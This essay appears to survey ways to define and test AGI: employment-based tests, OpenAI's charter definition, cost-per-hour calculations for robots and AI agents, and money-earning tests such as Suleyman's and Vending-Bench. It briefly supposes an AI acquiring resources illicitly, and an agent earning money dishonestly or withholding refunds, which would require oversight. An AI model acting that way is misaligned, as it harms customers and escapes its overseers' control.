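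Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company, has used O*NET to score its robots' abilities. O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations, and it describes the tasks, skills and abilities each one involves, including details such as how steady a worker's hands must be. This level of detail can lead people to add up a machine's separate abilities and assume that it can combine them. For example, a robot with steady hands and a good memory for drug names can't necessarily do a pharmacist's job.

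Cotra's proposal has the widest scope. Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI and suggests watching for a "self-sufficient" population of AI systems, which could keep running and copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The machines would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and repair the robots that do this work. They would also have to invent new technology as their supplies ran out.

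This differs from the employment test in two ways. First, Cotra would require the robots to be in place, while Nilsson would count machines that could run a power station even if they had never been put in charge of one. She considers this requirement a strength because she expects the AI industry to automate itself quickly once it can. Second, many human jobs would be unnecessary without humans. A self-sufficient population of machines would have no use for a marriage counsellor or a tour guide, so it could meet Cotra's standard without being able to do either job.

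| Test | What the machine must do | How much work it covers | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Be able to do jobs acceptably | Most jobs that people do for pay | For many of the jobs |
| Brooks | Care for an ageing man at home, and plan the first dialysis ward | Two jobs | For the care job |
| Ng | Learn and do secret work as well as a skilled person | Whatever remote work the judge chooses | No |
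| Aschenbrenner | Join a company and finish projects that take weeks | Computer-based jobs | No |
| Mann | Satisfy an employer for one to three months | Half of a basket of jobs, weighted by pay | Depends on the basket |
| Sanctuary AI | Show the abilities that O*NET lists | As much of O*NET as it can | For many occupations |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people with little supervision | Most economically valuable work | Depends on what "most" includes |
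| Cotra | Survive and multiply without people | Everything needed to make and run AI | Yes |

### OpenAI's definition

The best-known successor to Nilsson's test comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes its definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Nilsson's test but is harder to pass. An AI paralegal as good as a typical human one would do the job acceptably but wouldn't outperform humans. The word "autonomous" also rules out machines that need a person to supervise them, while Nilsson didn't specify whether supervision was allowed. The charter sets no limit on the machine's cost.

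*Unsocial Intelligence* objects that choosing "economically valuable" work involves a judgement about which work matters. A home health aide's paid care for an elderly man counts, but exactly the same care from his daughter, unpaid, probably doesn't. Nilsson's test has the same problem, since it covers jobs that people do for pay.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a different objection. A company can replace a worker with a machine that doesn't match her thinking, because the machine is cheap and the company can run thousands of copies. It is also possible for a machine to match human thinking in an area where nobody is hiring. The effect of AI on the labour market is worth measuring in its own right, but it is an indirect measure of intelligence.

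At the start of 2026, Cotra reported that Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. She disagreed because the model couldn't yet do some useful kinds of mental work. She thought that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in long-term memory, which would explain why they did worse on long projects than on single tasks.

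OpenAI apparently hadn't replaced the charter's definition by the middle of the year, since *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June, still discusses it. Disputes like the one between Ball and Cotra are hard to settle under that definition because the charter doesn't list the work or explain how to measure "most" of it. The definition also used to have financial consequences, since OpenAI's contract with Microsoft referred to AGI.

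### Four ways to count "most work"

The simplest way to count work is by job title. Nilsson's sample lists geographers and retail salespeople once each, but the United States has fewer than 2,000 geographers and more than three million retail salespeople. A machine that mastered a thousand rare occupations could do most of the jobs on the list while affecting very few workers. Counting workers is more natural, but one can also count wages or tasks.

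A 2020 estimate shows how much the choice matters. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used O*NET to work out which American jobs people could do entirely from home. They ruled out occupations if, for example, people worked outdoors every day or if operating vehicles and machinery was very important. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of jobs but 46% of wages.

Suppose a drop-in remote worker could do every one of those jobs perfectly, as well as a third of the work in all other jobs, such as a plumber's invoices or a nurse's records. The third is an assumption to make the arithmetic easy. The machine's share of all working time would then be 37% + (63% × 1/3) = 58%.

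| What we count | The machine's share | Is it "most work"? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs it can do completely | 37% | No |
| Wages for those jobs | 46% | No |
| Working time on tasks it can do | 58% | Yes |

A small improvement would let the machine pass Mann's test. Jobs that people can't do from home account for 54% of wages and 63% of workers. If the machine learned some of these jobs, and they paid the group's average wage, it would need only another 4.7% of all jobs to gain the missing 4% of wages (4 / (54 / 63) ≈ 4.7). It would then do about 42% of jobs, so it would still fall well short of half if we counted workers instead of wages.

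Dingel and Neiman studied which jobs people could do from home, not which jobs machines could do. They included most teaching, though many parents would now dispute whether a teacher on a screen does the same job. They also found that poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs that people can do from home, so the same machine could do most of the work in one country but not in another.

Counting tasks makes a machine look more capable than counting jobs does, because a few tasks it can't do can rule out many jobs. Suppose every job consists of 20 tasks and a machine can do 95% of all tasks, with the tasks it can't do spread randomly across jobs. It could do all 20 tasks in only about 36% of jobs, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

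*The AI revolution still no reason* explains how Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne arrived at their famous 2013 estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. With help from machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a program on those labels to estimate the probability of automation for about 700 occupations. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked instead at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9%. Many people in the "automatable" occupations spent part of their time on tasks that were difficult for machines, such as dealing with other people.

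### The jobs of two centuries ago

What counts as "most work" also changes over time. Around 1800, roughly three quarters of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2% do. Kohler, in *Will we ever run out of new jobs*, claims that we have already automated 90% of the jobs that used to exist and moved on to new and better ones. One of his examples is charcoal burning, which disappeared when industry switched to coal.

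If Kohler is right, somebody from 1800 could argue that machines already do most economically valuable work, and that AGI therefore arrived before the computer. The charter's word "autonomous" is a partial answer, because a tractor needs a driver. Machines let one farmer grow as much food as dozens had grown without them, although no machine took over a farm worker's whole job. But farm machinery is becoming more autonomous, and it would be silly to count a driverless tractor as progress toward AGI because it does work that people did in the early 1800s.

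We could fix the list of jobs at a particular date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* mentions a threshold, common in forecasting, under which AI must be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. A fixed list gives forecasters a test that doesn't change. But the list will slowly go out of date, and developers will have years to train their systems on exactly those roles.

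Updating the list instead causes the opposite problem. Suppose an economy has 100 equally common jobs. Machines learn to do 60 of them, and the people who lose those jobs move into 60 new ones that machines can't do. The same machines can do 60% of the jobs on the old list but none on the updated list, which has the 40 surviving jobs and the 60 new ones.

A machine of the kind Nilsson wanted would do well on both lists, because it could learn the new jobs about as quickly as people did. A system that can do 90% of the jobs of 2025 but hardly any that people invented afterwards has probably learned those particular jobs without learning how to pick up new ones.

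### Is it fair to demand more than any person can do?

Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult and that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered that human-level AI could hardly mean anything less, since people already do them all.

This is a good answer to the objection that the test is too hard for machines, but a weaker one to the objection that it is too hard for people. Humanity as a whole includes roofers, paralegals and geographers, but no single person can do half of the 1,500 jobs on Nilsson's list. A machine that could do them would be far more capable than any individual. By this argument, the employment test detects something closer to superintelligence, and a machine as capable and adaptable as an ordinary person would fail it.

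The strength of the objection depends partly on whether we count job titles or workers. Hall notes that some of Nilsson's jobs require years of training and experience, while an average person could start others immediately. Many of the easier jobs, such as shop work, packing and cleaning, employ large numbers of people. A healthy and adaptable adult might be able to learn jobs that employ a large part of the workforce, taking a few weeks for each, but these would make up far less than half of all job titles.

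Muehlhauser defends the test in his article for MIRI. He thinks many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of the exams on a long list if they had a lifetime to train for each one. An AGI with near-perfect memory, fast thinking and no need for sleep could presumably complete this training much sooner. This is a reasonable prediction of what an AGI would eventually do, but it relies on the machine having advantages that people lack. A machine that learned only as fast as a person, and forgot as much, could be generally intelligent and still fail the test.

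A single teachable system that passed the employment test would therefore do more than enough to show human-level intelligence, but failing the test would show very little. A fairer test would keep Nilsson's list but measure learning instead of the number of jobs mastered. Testers could draw ten jobs at random, give the machine three months of ordinary training in each, and compare it with people new to the jobs who got the same training. To show general intelligence, the machine would only have to do about as well as a person, who after three months would be a passable hotel receptionist, a slow but useful roofer's helper and nowhere near ready to work alone as a family counsellor.

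## Must the machine cost less than a human worker?

A machine that learned ten jobs as quickly as a human trainee might still cost a hundred times as much as the trainee. It would count as a success under Nilsson's employment test, because he asked only whether machines could do the work acceptably. But it would fail the milestones in the expert surveys, which require machines to work "more cheaply than human workers". A test needs a cost requirement if its purpose is to predict when machines will replace workers, but the requirement is much less useful for judging whether a machine is intelligent.

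### Why the price might matter

AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes two meanings of "human-level AI". One is a machine that can reproduce what a human does, regardless of the machine's cost or speed. The other is a machine that can replace a human, so it must be about as cheap as the human and work in the same situations.

AI Impacts gives the example of a machine that reproduces human behaviour for $10 billion a year. It would be a major scientific achievement, but employers would not replace workers with it because it would cost far more than their wages. If this were the first AGI, someone could predict the year of its arrival correctly and still be wrong to expect mass unemployment that year. AI Impacts therefore considers a machine that can do the same for the price of a human worker more relevant to questions about jobs, very fast economic growth or AI development that speeds itself up.

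Grace (2015) writes in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that a machine that matches human workers at any price could plausibly arrive years before one that does so at human cost. She suggests that people often imagine the two arriving together because they don't distinguish between them. If a forecasting question doesn't mention cost, some answers may be dates for the first machine and others for the second.

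A cost clause also makes human help harder to hide. A robot that makes coffee with help from two engineers off camera may look autonomous in a video, but the cost of the coffee includes their salaries.

### Why the price might not matter

The main argument against a cost clause is that prices depend on hardware and wages as well as on intelligence. A program might do a bookkeeper's work for $25 an hour in a town where bookkeepers earn $20. If the price of computing falls by a third, or bookkeepers get a raise to $30, the program becomes cheaper than a person without any change to its code.

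The price of computing can also fall quickly. According to *Burning the Bridge* (2026), which cites Stanford's AI Index, text from a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a knowledge benchmark cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of AI agents on 690 workplace tasks, Qwen3.5 did better than GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost.

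If prices kept falling at that rate, a cost clause might delay the arrival of AGI by only a year or two. But AI Impacts warns against inferring the delay from falling hardware prices, because the first human-level system might be both much slower and much more expensive than a person.

A machine that costs more than a human worker could still matter a great deal. AI Impacts thinks the definition of human-level AI that ignores cost is the important one for predicting how people will react to such a system, or whether it might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. A government might pay $10,000 an hour for a machine that designed weapons better than its own engineers did.

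Another difficulty is that AGI could change the wages it has to beat. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from an AI research institute, illustrates this with a standard model of the economy:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

Here *Y* is total output, *A* the level of technology, *L* the amount of labour and *K* the amount of capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more unit of labour adds, which is *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ. Since *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as labour becomes more plentiful, and machines that can do any job add to the supply of labour.

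If *a* is 0.6 and machines multiply the supply of labour by ten while technology and capital stay the same, the wage falls to about 40% of its old level (10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.40), so a $20 wage would become about $8. In practice, companies would stop adding machines once wages had fallen to what the machines cost, so people and machines might end up costing about the same. A machine could then only just pass or fail the cost clause because its widespread use had lowered wages.

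The essay accepts that better technology and more capital could keep wages high for many years. Either way, a tester could avoid the problem by using wages from a fixed year, adjusted for inflation.

### Reeves's rule

Daniel Reeves, who writes a newsletter about AGI, included a cost clause in the rules of his Manifold market on the year AGI will arrive. The market concerns mental ability, so he left out robotics and used Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker as his model. Under his rule, a system doesn't count as AGI if it is both slower than a person and more expensive than hiring one at market rates.

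Reeves treats mixed cases differently. A slow system could count if it is cheap enough, and an expensive one if it is fast enough, as long as using it instead of hiring a person would commonly make sense. Customers already weigh price against speed in this way. Someone who needs a long report translated by next week might accept a slow machine translation at a tenth of the usual fee, while a lawyer with an hour left before a deadline might pay double for an instant one.

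Reeves admits that he hasn't set the exact threshold, and he asked people not to trade until he had clarified the rules. The comparison also depends on whether "more expensive" refers to an hour or to a finished job. A machine that costs $10 an hour is cheaper by the hour than a worker paid $20, but if it works at a quarter of the worker's speed, it costs $40 to do what the worker does in an hour.

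The result also depends on which workers the machine is compared with. In the comments, Reeves pointed out that AI might first undercut the cheapest and least skilled remote workers, so he suggested setting the threshold at the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country. He also considered asking whether bosses hiring for remote jobs generally prefer AI to people, or whether they hire people only for their physical skills or for legal and public relations reasons. The second wording is better because employers may keep people for reasons unrelated to how well the machine works, as hospitals have with radiologists, and it allows for this.

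### Two kinds of minimum-wage criterion

A minimum-wage criterion uses the legal minimum wage instead of the market wage. The machine must either cost no more than the minimum wage (the cost form) or earn at least that much (the earnings form).

Neither form appears to have a canonical source. The closest statement to the cost form may be a remark by the economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Foresight Institute, about machines "doing almost all jobs at a cost below human subsistence wages". Hanson was describing the distant future rather than proposing a test. A subsistence wage is what a person needs to survive, and may be less than the legal minimum wage.

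The closest question to the earnings form of the test is Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*. The AI starts with no more than $100 and must earn the money without gambling. The question sets a total but no hourly rate, so the AI could take a weekend or most of a year. A person earning the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would need about 1,380 hours to earn $10,000, or roughly eight months of full-time work.

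A machine can meet one form and fail the other. If it writes product descriptions for $3 per hour of work but nobody buys them, it meets only the cost form. If it earns $12 an hour and costs $18 an hour to run, it loses money but still meets the earnings form, provided the rule counts revenue rather than profit.

Both forms also need a definition of an hour. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that AI has broken the link between working time and economic value, since software can process a medical case in seconds, while a diagnostician would take much longer. If a system costs $30 an hour to run and does in that hour what would take a person 100 hours, it costs $0.30 per human-equivalent hour.

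The threshold varies widely from place to place because minimum wages do. In 2026 the minimum is $17 an hour in New York City and €13.90 (roughly $16) in Germany. Mexico's general minimum is a little over $2 an hour, assuming an eight-hour day. Sweden and Denmark have no statutory minimum, so they provide no threshold. A machine that costs $10 per human-equivalent hour would therefore pass in Manhattan and Berlin but fail in Mexico City and in Alabama, where the lower federal minimum applies.

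Two recent methods take local costs into account. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) assesses for each country whether machines can do a task well enough at an acceptable cost. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses different wages for the United States and China, and multiplies US wages by 1.3 to include benefits such as healthcare and paid leave. By this method, a worker earning the federal minimum wage costs an employer about $9.43 an hour.

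A minimum-wage criterion suits entry-level work best, because employers often pay dishwashers and hand packers close to the minimum. It is far too strict for skilled work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, puts the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour at best. A machine that did the same work for $30 would save an employer $90 an hour, yet it would fail the criterion because $30 is more than almost any country's minimum wage. A test of economic viability should compare the machine's cost with that of people who do the same job.

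### Calculating the cost of an hour's work

A robot's purchase price reveals little unless we also know how long the robot lasts, how fast it works and how often it fails. The following formula combines these:

Cost per human-equivalent hour = (capital + energy + maintenance + computing + supervision) / relative speed + (1 − success rate) × human wage

The items in the first bracket are the costs of running the machine for an hour. Relative speed is 1 for a machine as fast as a person and 0.5 for one that takes twice as long. The last part is the cost of paying a person to redo the tasks the machine fails.

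Take an invented robot that costs $20,000 and works 2,000 hours a year for three years. An hour of its time costs:

| Item | Cost per hour of running |
|---|---|
| Capital ($20,000 / 6,000 hours) | $3.33 |
| Energy | $0.09 |
| Maintenance | $1.50 |
| Computing | $1.00 |
| Supervision | $2.00 |
| **Total** | **$7.92** |

If the robot works at half human speed, it needs two hours to do an hour's worth of human work, which costs $15.84. If it succeeds 90% of the time and a worker on $20 an hour redoes the rest, the failures add $2:

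$7.92 / 0.5 + 0.10 × $20 = $17.84

The robot costs less than the worker paid $20 an hour, but more than twice the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Even if the robot were free, its other costs would come to $11.18 per human-equivalent hour, still above the minimum wage.

The robot's cost advantage over the $20 worker is also fragile. It would disappear if the robot's speed fell from 50% to 44% of a person's, or if its success rate fell below about 79%. At the 56% success rate that Figure reported for household chores, the hypothetical robot would cost $24.64.

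The formula leaves out the cost of failures that nobody notices or that do more than waste time. A robot that drops a full coffee pot makes a mess and ruins the pot, and one that leaves a burner on could do far more damage.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

The $2 for supervision is based on one person, paid $20 an hour, looking after ten robots. If each robot needs its own supervisor, running a robot for an hour costs $25.92 instead of $7.92, and the total rises to $53.84 per human-equivalent hour. The robot would cost more than a human worker even if it worked at full human speed and never failed, because the supervisor alone would cost as much as the worker.

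| Robots per supervisor | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $53.84 |
| 2 | $33.84 |
| 5 | $21.84 |
| 7 | $19.55 |
| 10 | $17.84 |
| 20 | $15.84 |

The hypothetical robot is therefore cheaper than the $20 worker only when one person can supervise at least seven robots. Better software makes robots more reliable, which reduces the cost of both supervising them and redoing failed tasks.

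However, low supervision costs don't always mean that a robot is autonomous. A company could hire operators abroad for $5 an hour to control the robots remotely. If the robots worked at 80% of human speed without failures, the work a human does in an hour would cost $13.65 ($10.92 / 0.8). That is well below the $20 wage, even though the robots would have no intelligence of their own. A cost clause is therefore useful only alongside a rule against teleoperation.

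Software agents have the same supervision problem. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of people and AI agents. In these simulations, output stops growing when there are more agents than the human developers can supervise, and for some kinds of agent, the team keeps paying even when adding more no longer improves the result.

### What robots cost in 2025 and 2026

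The invented robot's $20,000 price is realistic. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, give prices or estimates for several robots. Spreading each price over the same 6,000 hours gives the capital cost of an hour's use:

| Robot | Price | Capital cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | $2.25 |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 | $3.33 |
| Galaxea R1 Lite | $40,000 | $6.67 |
| Figure 03 | $130,000 | $21.67 |
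| Boston Dynamics Stretch | $300,000–500,000 | $50–83 |

On these assumptions, Figure 03 costs more than a worker paid $20 an hour, even before counting electricity. Stretch costs more still, but warehouses use it commercially to unload heavy boxes, apparently faster than people do. A warehouse may also use it for far more than 6,000 hours, which would lower its hourly cost.

Robot prices are likely to fall. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) reports that the cheapest full-size humanoids sell for well under $20,000, and that one leading manufacturer's average price has dropped sharply from about $85,000 in 2023. RethinkX is optimistic about how quickly robots will disrupt the economy, but it points out that the cost of an hour's labour matters more than the purchase price.

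The speed assumed for the invented robot is more optimistic than the assumed price. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. The invented robot would cost $25.76 per human-equivalent hour at a third of human speed, and $81.20 at a tenth.

Rivière and Denain reply that a robot can make up for its slowness by working 20 hours a day. This lowers the cost only by spreading the purchase price over more hours. If the invented robot ran 20 hours every day and still lasted three years, its capital cost would fall from $3.33 to $0.91 an hour. At a third of human speed, the total would then be $18.51, just below the human wage. At a tenth, it would still be about $57, because the robot would need energy, maintenance, computing and supervision for every extra hour. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*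 that NEO runs for four hours on a charge, so it would also have to stop often to recharge.

The economics already look much better for simple, repetitive work. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from the company DYNA that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. At the invented robot's running costs, this work would cost $13.32 per human-equivalent hour. DYNA's robots have also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients. However, towels and napkins are far more uniform than the contents of a stranger's kitchen.

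Most homes also can't keep a household robot busy for 2,000 hours a year. Fortune (2025) compares NEO with a housekeeper who charges $170 to $220 a visit. At one $220 visit a week, the housekeeper would cost more than the $20,000 robot in under two years, so the robot might be a good deal. This comparison assumes that the robot can do everything the housekeeper does. It also leaves out the cost of the remote operator who, according to the same article, carries out the chores.

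*This Week in Robotic Learning #14* instead values a household robot by the time it saves. A $1,000 robot is worth buying if it saves 53 hours over five years, which values an hour at about $19. At that rate, a $20,000 robot has to save about 1,060 hours, or four hours a week, a modest share of the roughly 28 hours of chores a household has each week. But it has to save those hours reliably, and the newsletter describes general-purpose humanoids as a long way from justifying their price. Rivière and Denain point out that an owner who is out all day may not care how slowly the robot works, as long as nobody has to watch it.

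Forecasting questions about household robots often set no price or only a purchase price. Under Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, one trader asked "For what price?" The suggested answer was that the robot should cost no more than hiring people for five years. At $20 an hour, the five-year total would be $200,000 for 2,000 hours a year but $26,000 for five hours a week. On a related question, listed on the page for Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), forecasters have put a 45% chance on a general-purpose robot that can learn tasks from video going on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Even at that purchase price, the robot's labour could still be expensive.

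### What AI agents cost per finished task

Software agents need no motors or batteries, so computing and human checking make up most of their costs. In December 2025 Ord used a chart from METR to estimate what agents cost per human-equivalent hour of software engineering. For a task that an agent completes in half of its attempts, he divided the cost of an attempt by the hours the task takes a person.

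The agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The agents cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as the human engineer. The cost of o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the longest it could manage.

Ord cautions that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and might be several times too high, but his figures don't include the cost of failure. If an engineer redoes the half of the tasks that the agent fails, GPT-5's work costs $13 + 0.5 × $120 = $73 an hour on the shorter tasks and $180 on the longer ones. It would be worth using for the 45-minute tasks but not for the two-hour ones.

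Ord concludes that the hourly cost of the most capable agents is probably rising, so part of METR's trend comes from increased spending on computing. This can be consistent with the hundredfold fall in cost that *WorkBench Revisited* found, because the price of doing a particular task falls quickly while the hardest tasks that AI can do at any given time remain expensive. *Burning the Bridge* cautions that the price of an agent's work can differ from the price per token. According to Ord, the number of tokens a system generates per task has grown by a factor of about 100,000 over seven years.

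A company could also let the agent try again instead of paying a person to redo its failures. The cost then depends heavily on reliability. If mistakes happen at a constant rate, an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks will complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. At $5 per human-equivalent hour attempted, finished work costs:

| Length of task | Attempts needed on average | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
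|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 | $10 |
| 4 hours | 4 | $20 |
| 8 hours | 16 | $80 |
| 10 hours | 32 | $160 |

This agent is cheaper than a $120 engineer on tasks of up to about nine hours. Halving its price would extend that to only about 11 hours, while doubling the length of task it can complete on half its attempts would extend it to about 18 hours. A cost clause therefore partly measures ability, because an unreliable machine has to repeat much of its work. This calculation is simplified, since an agent that has misunderstood a task may fail it every time.

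Two benchmarks show how much failures add to the cost of completed work. In *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026), two coding agents each completed 12% of their tasks on a mobile app, at $1.30 and $3.50 per attempt. Divided by the success rate, that is about $11 and $29 per completed task. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had agents write tasks for training other AI systems. Including the money spent on rejected work, each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69. One model cost 2.3 times as much as another with almost the same quality score.

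These are still low prices for skilled work, but someone has to check which attempts succeeded. If an engineer on $120 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each attempt by the cheaper mobile-app agent, each review costs $20, while each attempt costs $1.30. With a 12% success rate, each completed task costs about $178, almost all of it for the engineer's time.

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that good performance and a low price per use don't guarantee a positive return. It cites research in which agents with comparable accuracy needed different amounts of human checking to meet the same standard. Better agents reduce the cost of checking. In *WorkBench Revisited*, the best agent's success rate rose from 43% in 2024 to 97.7% in 2026, so reviewers would now find far fewer failures on those tasks.

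### Where computer vision was cheaper than people

Economists had already found a large gap between the tasks AI could do and the tasks worth paying to automate. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the use of AI to interpret images, known as computer vision, in tasks such as checking products for defects.

According to The Decoder, 36% of US jobs outside agriculture had at least one task that computer vision could automate, but only 8% had one that was worth automating. All the tasks that computer vision could automate, including those not worth automating, accounted for 1.6% of US pay. Brookings reports that automation was technically feasible for 80% of vision tasks but both feasible and cost-effective for only 23%, as measured by pay.

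The researchers attribute this to the "large upfront costs" of AI systems (Fortune, 2024). A firm has to adapt the software to its own products and cameras, and a small firm may never recover the expense. If a system costs $100,000 to set up and saves a workshop $10,000 of labour a year, the owner will probably keep checking the products by eye. If a supplier can sell the same system to a hundred workshops, each has to cover only $1,000 of the set-up cost, and the system becomes economical even though its vision has not improved.

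Two years later, a team that included several of the same researchers examined 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). In their model, firms choose how accurate a system to buy, instead of only whether to automate. Moderate accuracy is often cheap, but each further improvement costs more than the last, and going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more.

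Li and colleagues found that individual firms could cost-effectively automate vision tasks that make up about 11% of the pay for all such tasks. That share rises sharply if one supplier can serve the whole economy. The earlier 23% estimate came from a model that measures something different, so the lower figure doesn't mean that computer vision had become less useful.

Most of the savings for individual firms came from partial automation, in which software does the easier part of a task and people do the rest. Li and colleagues expect that this will often remain the cheapest arrangement in the long run, even where full automation is technically possible. A cost clause that compares a machine only with an unaided person would not account for this. If a piece of work costs $100 when done by a person, $80 by a machine and $50 by the two together, the machine is cheaper than the person, but a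 sensible firm will still use both.

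## Is earning money without human help a good test?

To make money on its own, an AI agent would have to find something people want, buy or make it, sell it at a good price and keep this up for months. Earning money is a reasonable test of whether an agent can run a long project unsupervised, but a poor test of general intelligence. An agent can also make money through luck, dishonesty or help from people. The shops and cafés that AI agents ran in 2026 lost money, and the best results so far come from vending machines.

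### Suleyman's proposal

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became Microsoft's AI chief, proposed the best-known version in 2023. In his "modern Turing test", an AI receives $100,000 and has to make $1 million. His instruction, as quoted in Analytics India Magazine, is to do this on a retail web platform in "a few months". According to Fortune (2023), the AI must come up with an original product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale.

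People may still do some of the work. In a column for MIT Technology Review, Suleyman accepted that a person would have to open the bank account, sign the contracts and approve some of the decisions. Opening the account and signing the contracts are formalities, but approving decisions could matter a lot. If the AI suggests ten products and a person with retail experience rejects the nine bad ones, the person has made the most important decision in the business.

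Suleyman doesn't claim that a machine that passes is AGI. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* quotes an account of his term "artificial capable intelligence" (ACI), which means programs that can set goals and complete complex tasks with minimal human intervention. He considers ACI a more achievable goal than AGI. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) quotes him as wanting to know whether the machine can have a meaningful impact in the world, not "whether the machine is intelligent as such". *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he held the same view in January 2026, and that by then he also wanted the AI to make the money legally.

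The instruction to "make $1 million" could refer to sales or profit, and the test is demanding only if it means profit. A shop that buys goods for $95 and sells them for $100 could sell and restock its $100,000 of goods about ten times and report more than $1 million in sales, but its profit would be only about $50,000.

### Why one success proves little

Suppose an agent knows nothing about business and simply gambles. It makes only fair bets, on which the average gain is zero, and stops when it has either $1 million or nothing. Fair bets don't change the average, so its average final balance must still be $100,000. If *p* is the probability of reaching $1 million:

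*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = $100,000, so *p* = 0.1

The gambler therefore passes one time in ten. No strategy of fair bets can pass more often, because an agent that sometimes stops with money left over reaches $1 million less often. If ten companies each let such an agent try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and the public would probably hear only about the successes.

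Suleyman's instruction rules out casinos by requiring the AI to sell things, but selling can also be a gamble. An agent could spend the whole $100,000 on one kind of toy, hoping it becomes a craze. If it does, the agent may look very good at judging what children want, even if it was only lucky.

Hackaday made a related objection soon after the proposal. Most people couldn't turn $100,000 into $1 million, so by this measure most people aren't intelligent, while a simple script that picked mutual funds might manage it given enough time. Suleyman's six-month deadline rules out the script, but most people would still fail. A business has to grow by 47% every month to grow tenfold in six months (10^(1/6) ≈ 1.47), which very few shopkeepers have ever done.

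### What a sounder version would require

The test should consist of several runs, announced in advance. With five runs, the gambler has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice and a less than 1% chance of succeeding at least three times, so three successes would be good evidence of something other than luck. The average balance is less reliable over so few runs, because the gambler has a 41% chance of at least one success, which is enough to bring the average to $200,000. The runs should also take place at different times, because five copies of the same agent running at once may all pick the same toy.

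The test should include a comparison group of experienced online sellers with the same starting money, deadline and permission to hire help. If half of them reach $1 million, the market was unusually favorable that year. If none of them does, an agent that reaches $400,000 every time may be a better seller than any of them, even though it fails Suleyman's test.

The test should deduct all costs, including computing, rent, wages and the time of the engineers who look after the agent. The earnings form of the minimum-wage criterion also leaves out these costs if it counts revenue instead of profit.

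Somebody independent has to read the agent's messages to check that it acted lawfully, because a customer who never gets a refund can't tell whether the agent forgot or refused to send it.

**A record of human help.** An agent should be free to hire people, as human shopkeepers do, if it pays them from its revenue. But a person who corrects the agent's decisions is doing part of the agent's job. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a sensible way to handle physical help. Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, had put seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs staff would restock the machines or help with orders when an agent asked, but charged the agent a fee.

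### Simulated vending machines

A simulation makes it easy to repeat a run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. The model searched the web for products, emailed wholesalers and instructed a second program to stock the machine and set prices. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determined how much customers bought at each price. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or ended early if the model couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

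The researchers, who founded Andon Labs, ran each model five times and scored it on its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. These are some of the results:

| Operator | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | Only one run |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score is higher than the human result, but the comparison is weak. The human result comes from one person, who had five hours and got through only 67 simulated days. Claude's score also includes a lot of unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash. In its most successful run, Claude kept ordering new goods instead of using what was already in storage.

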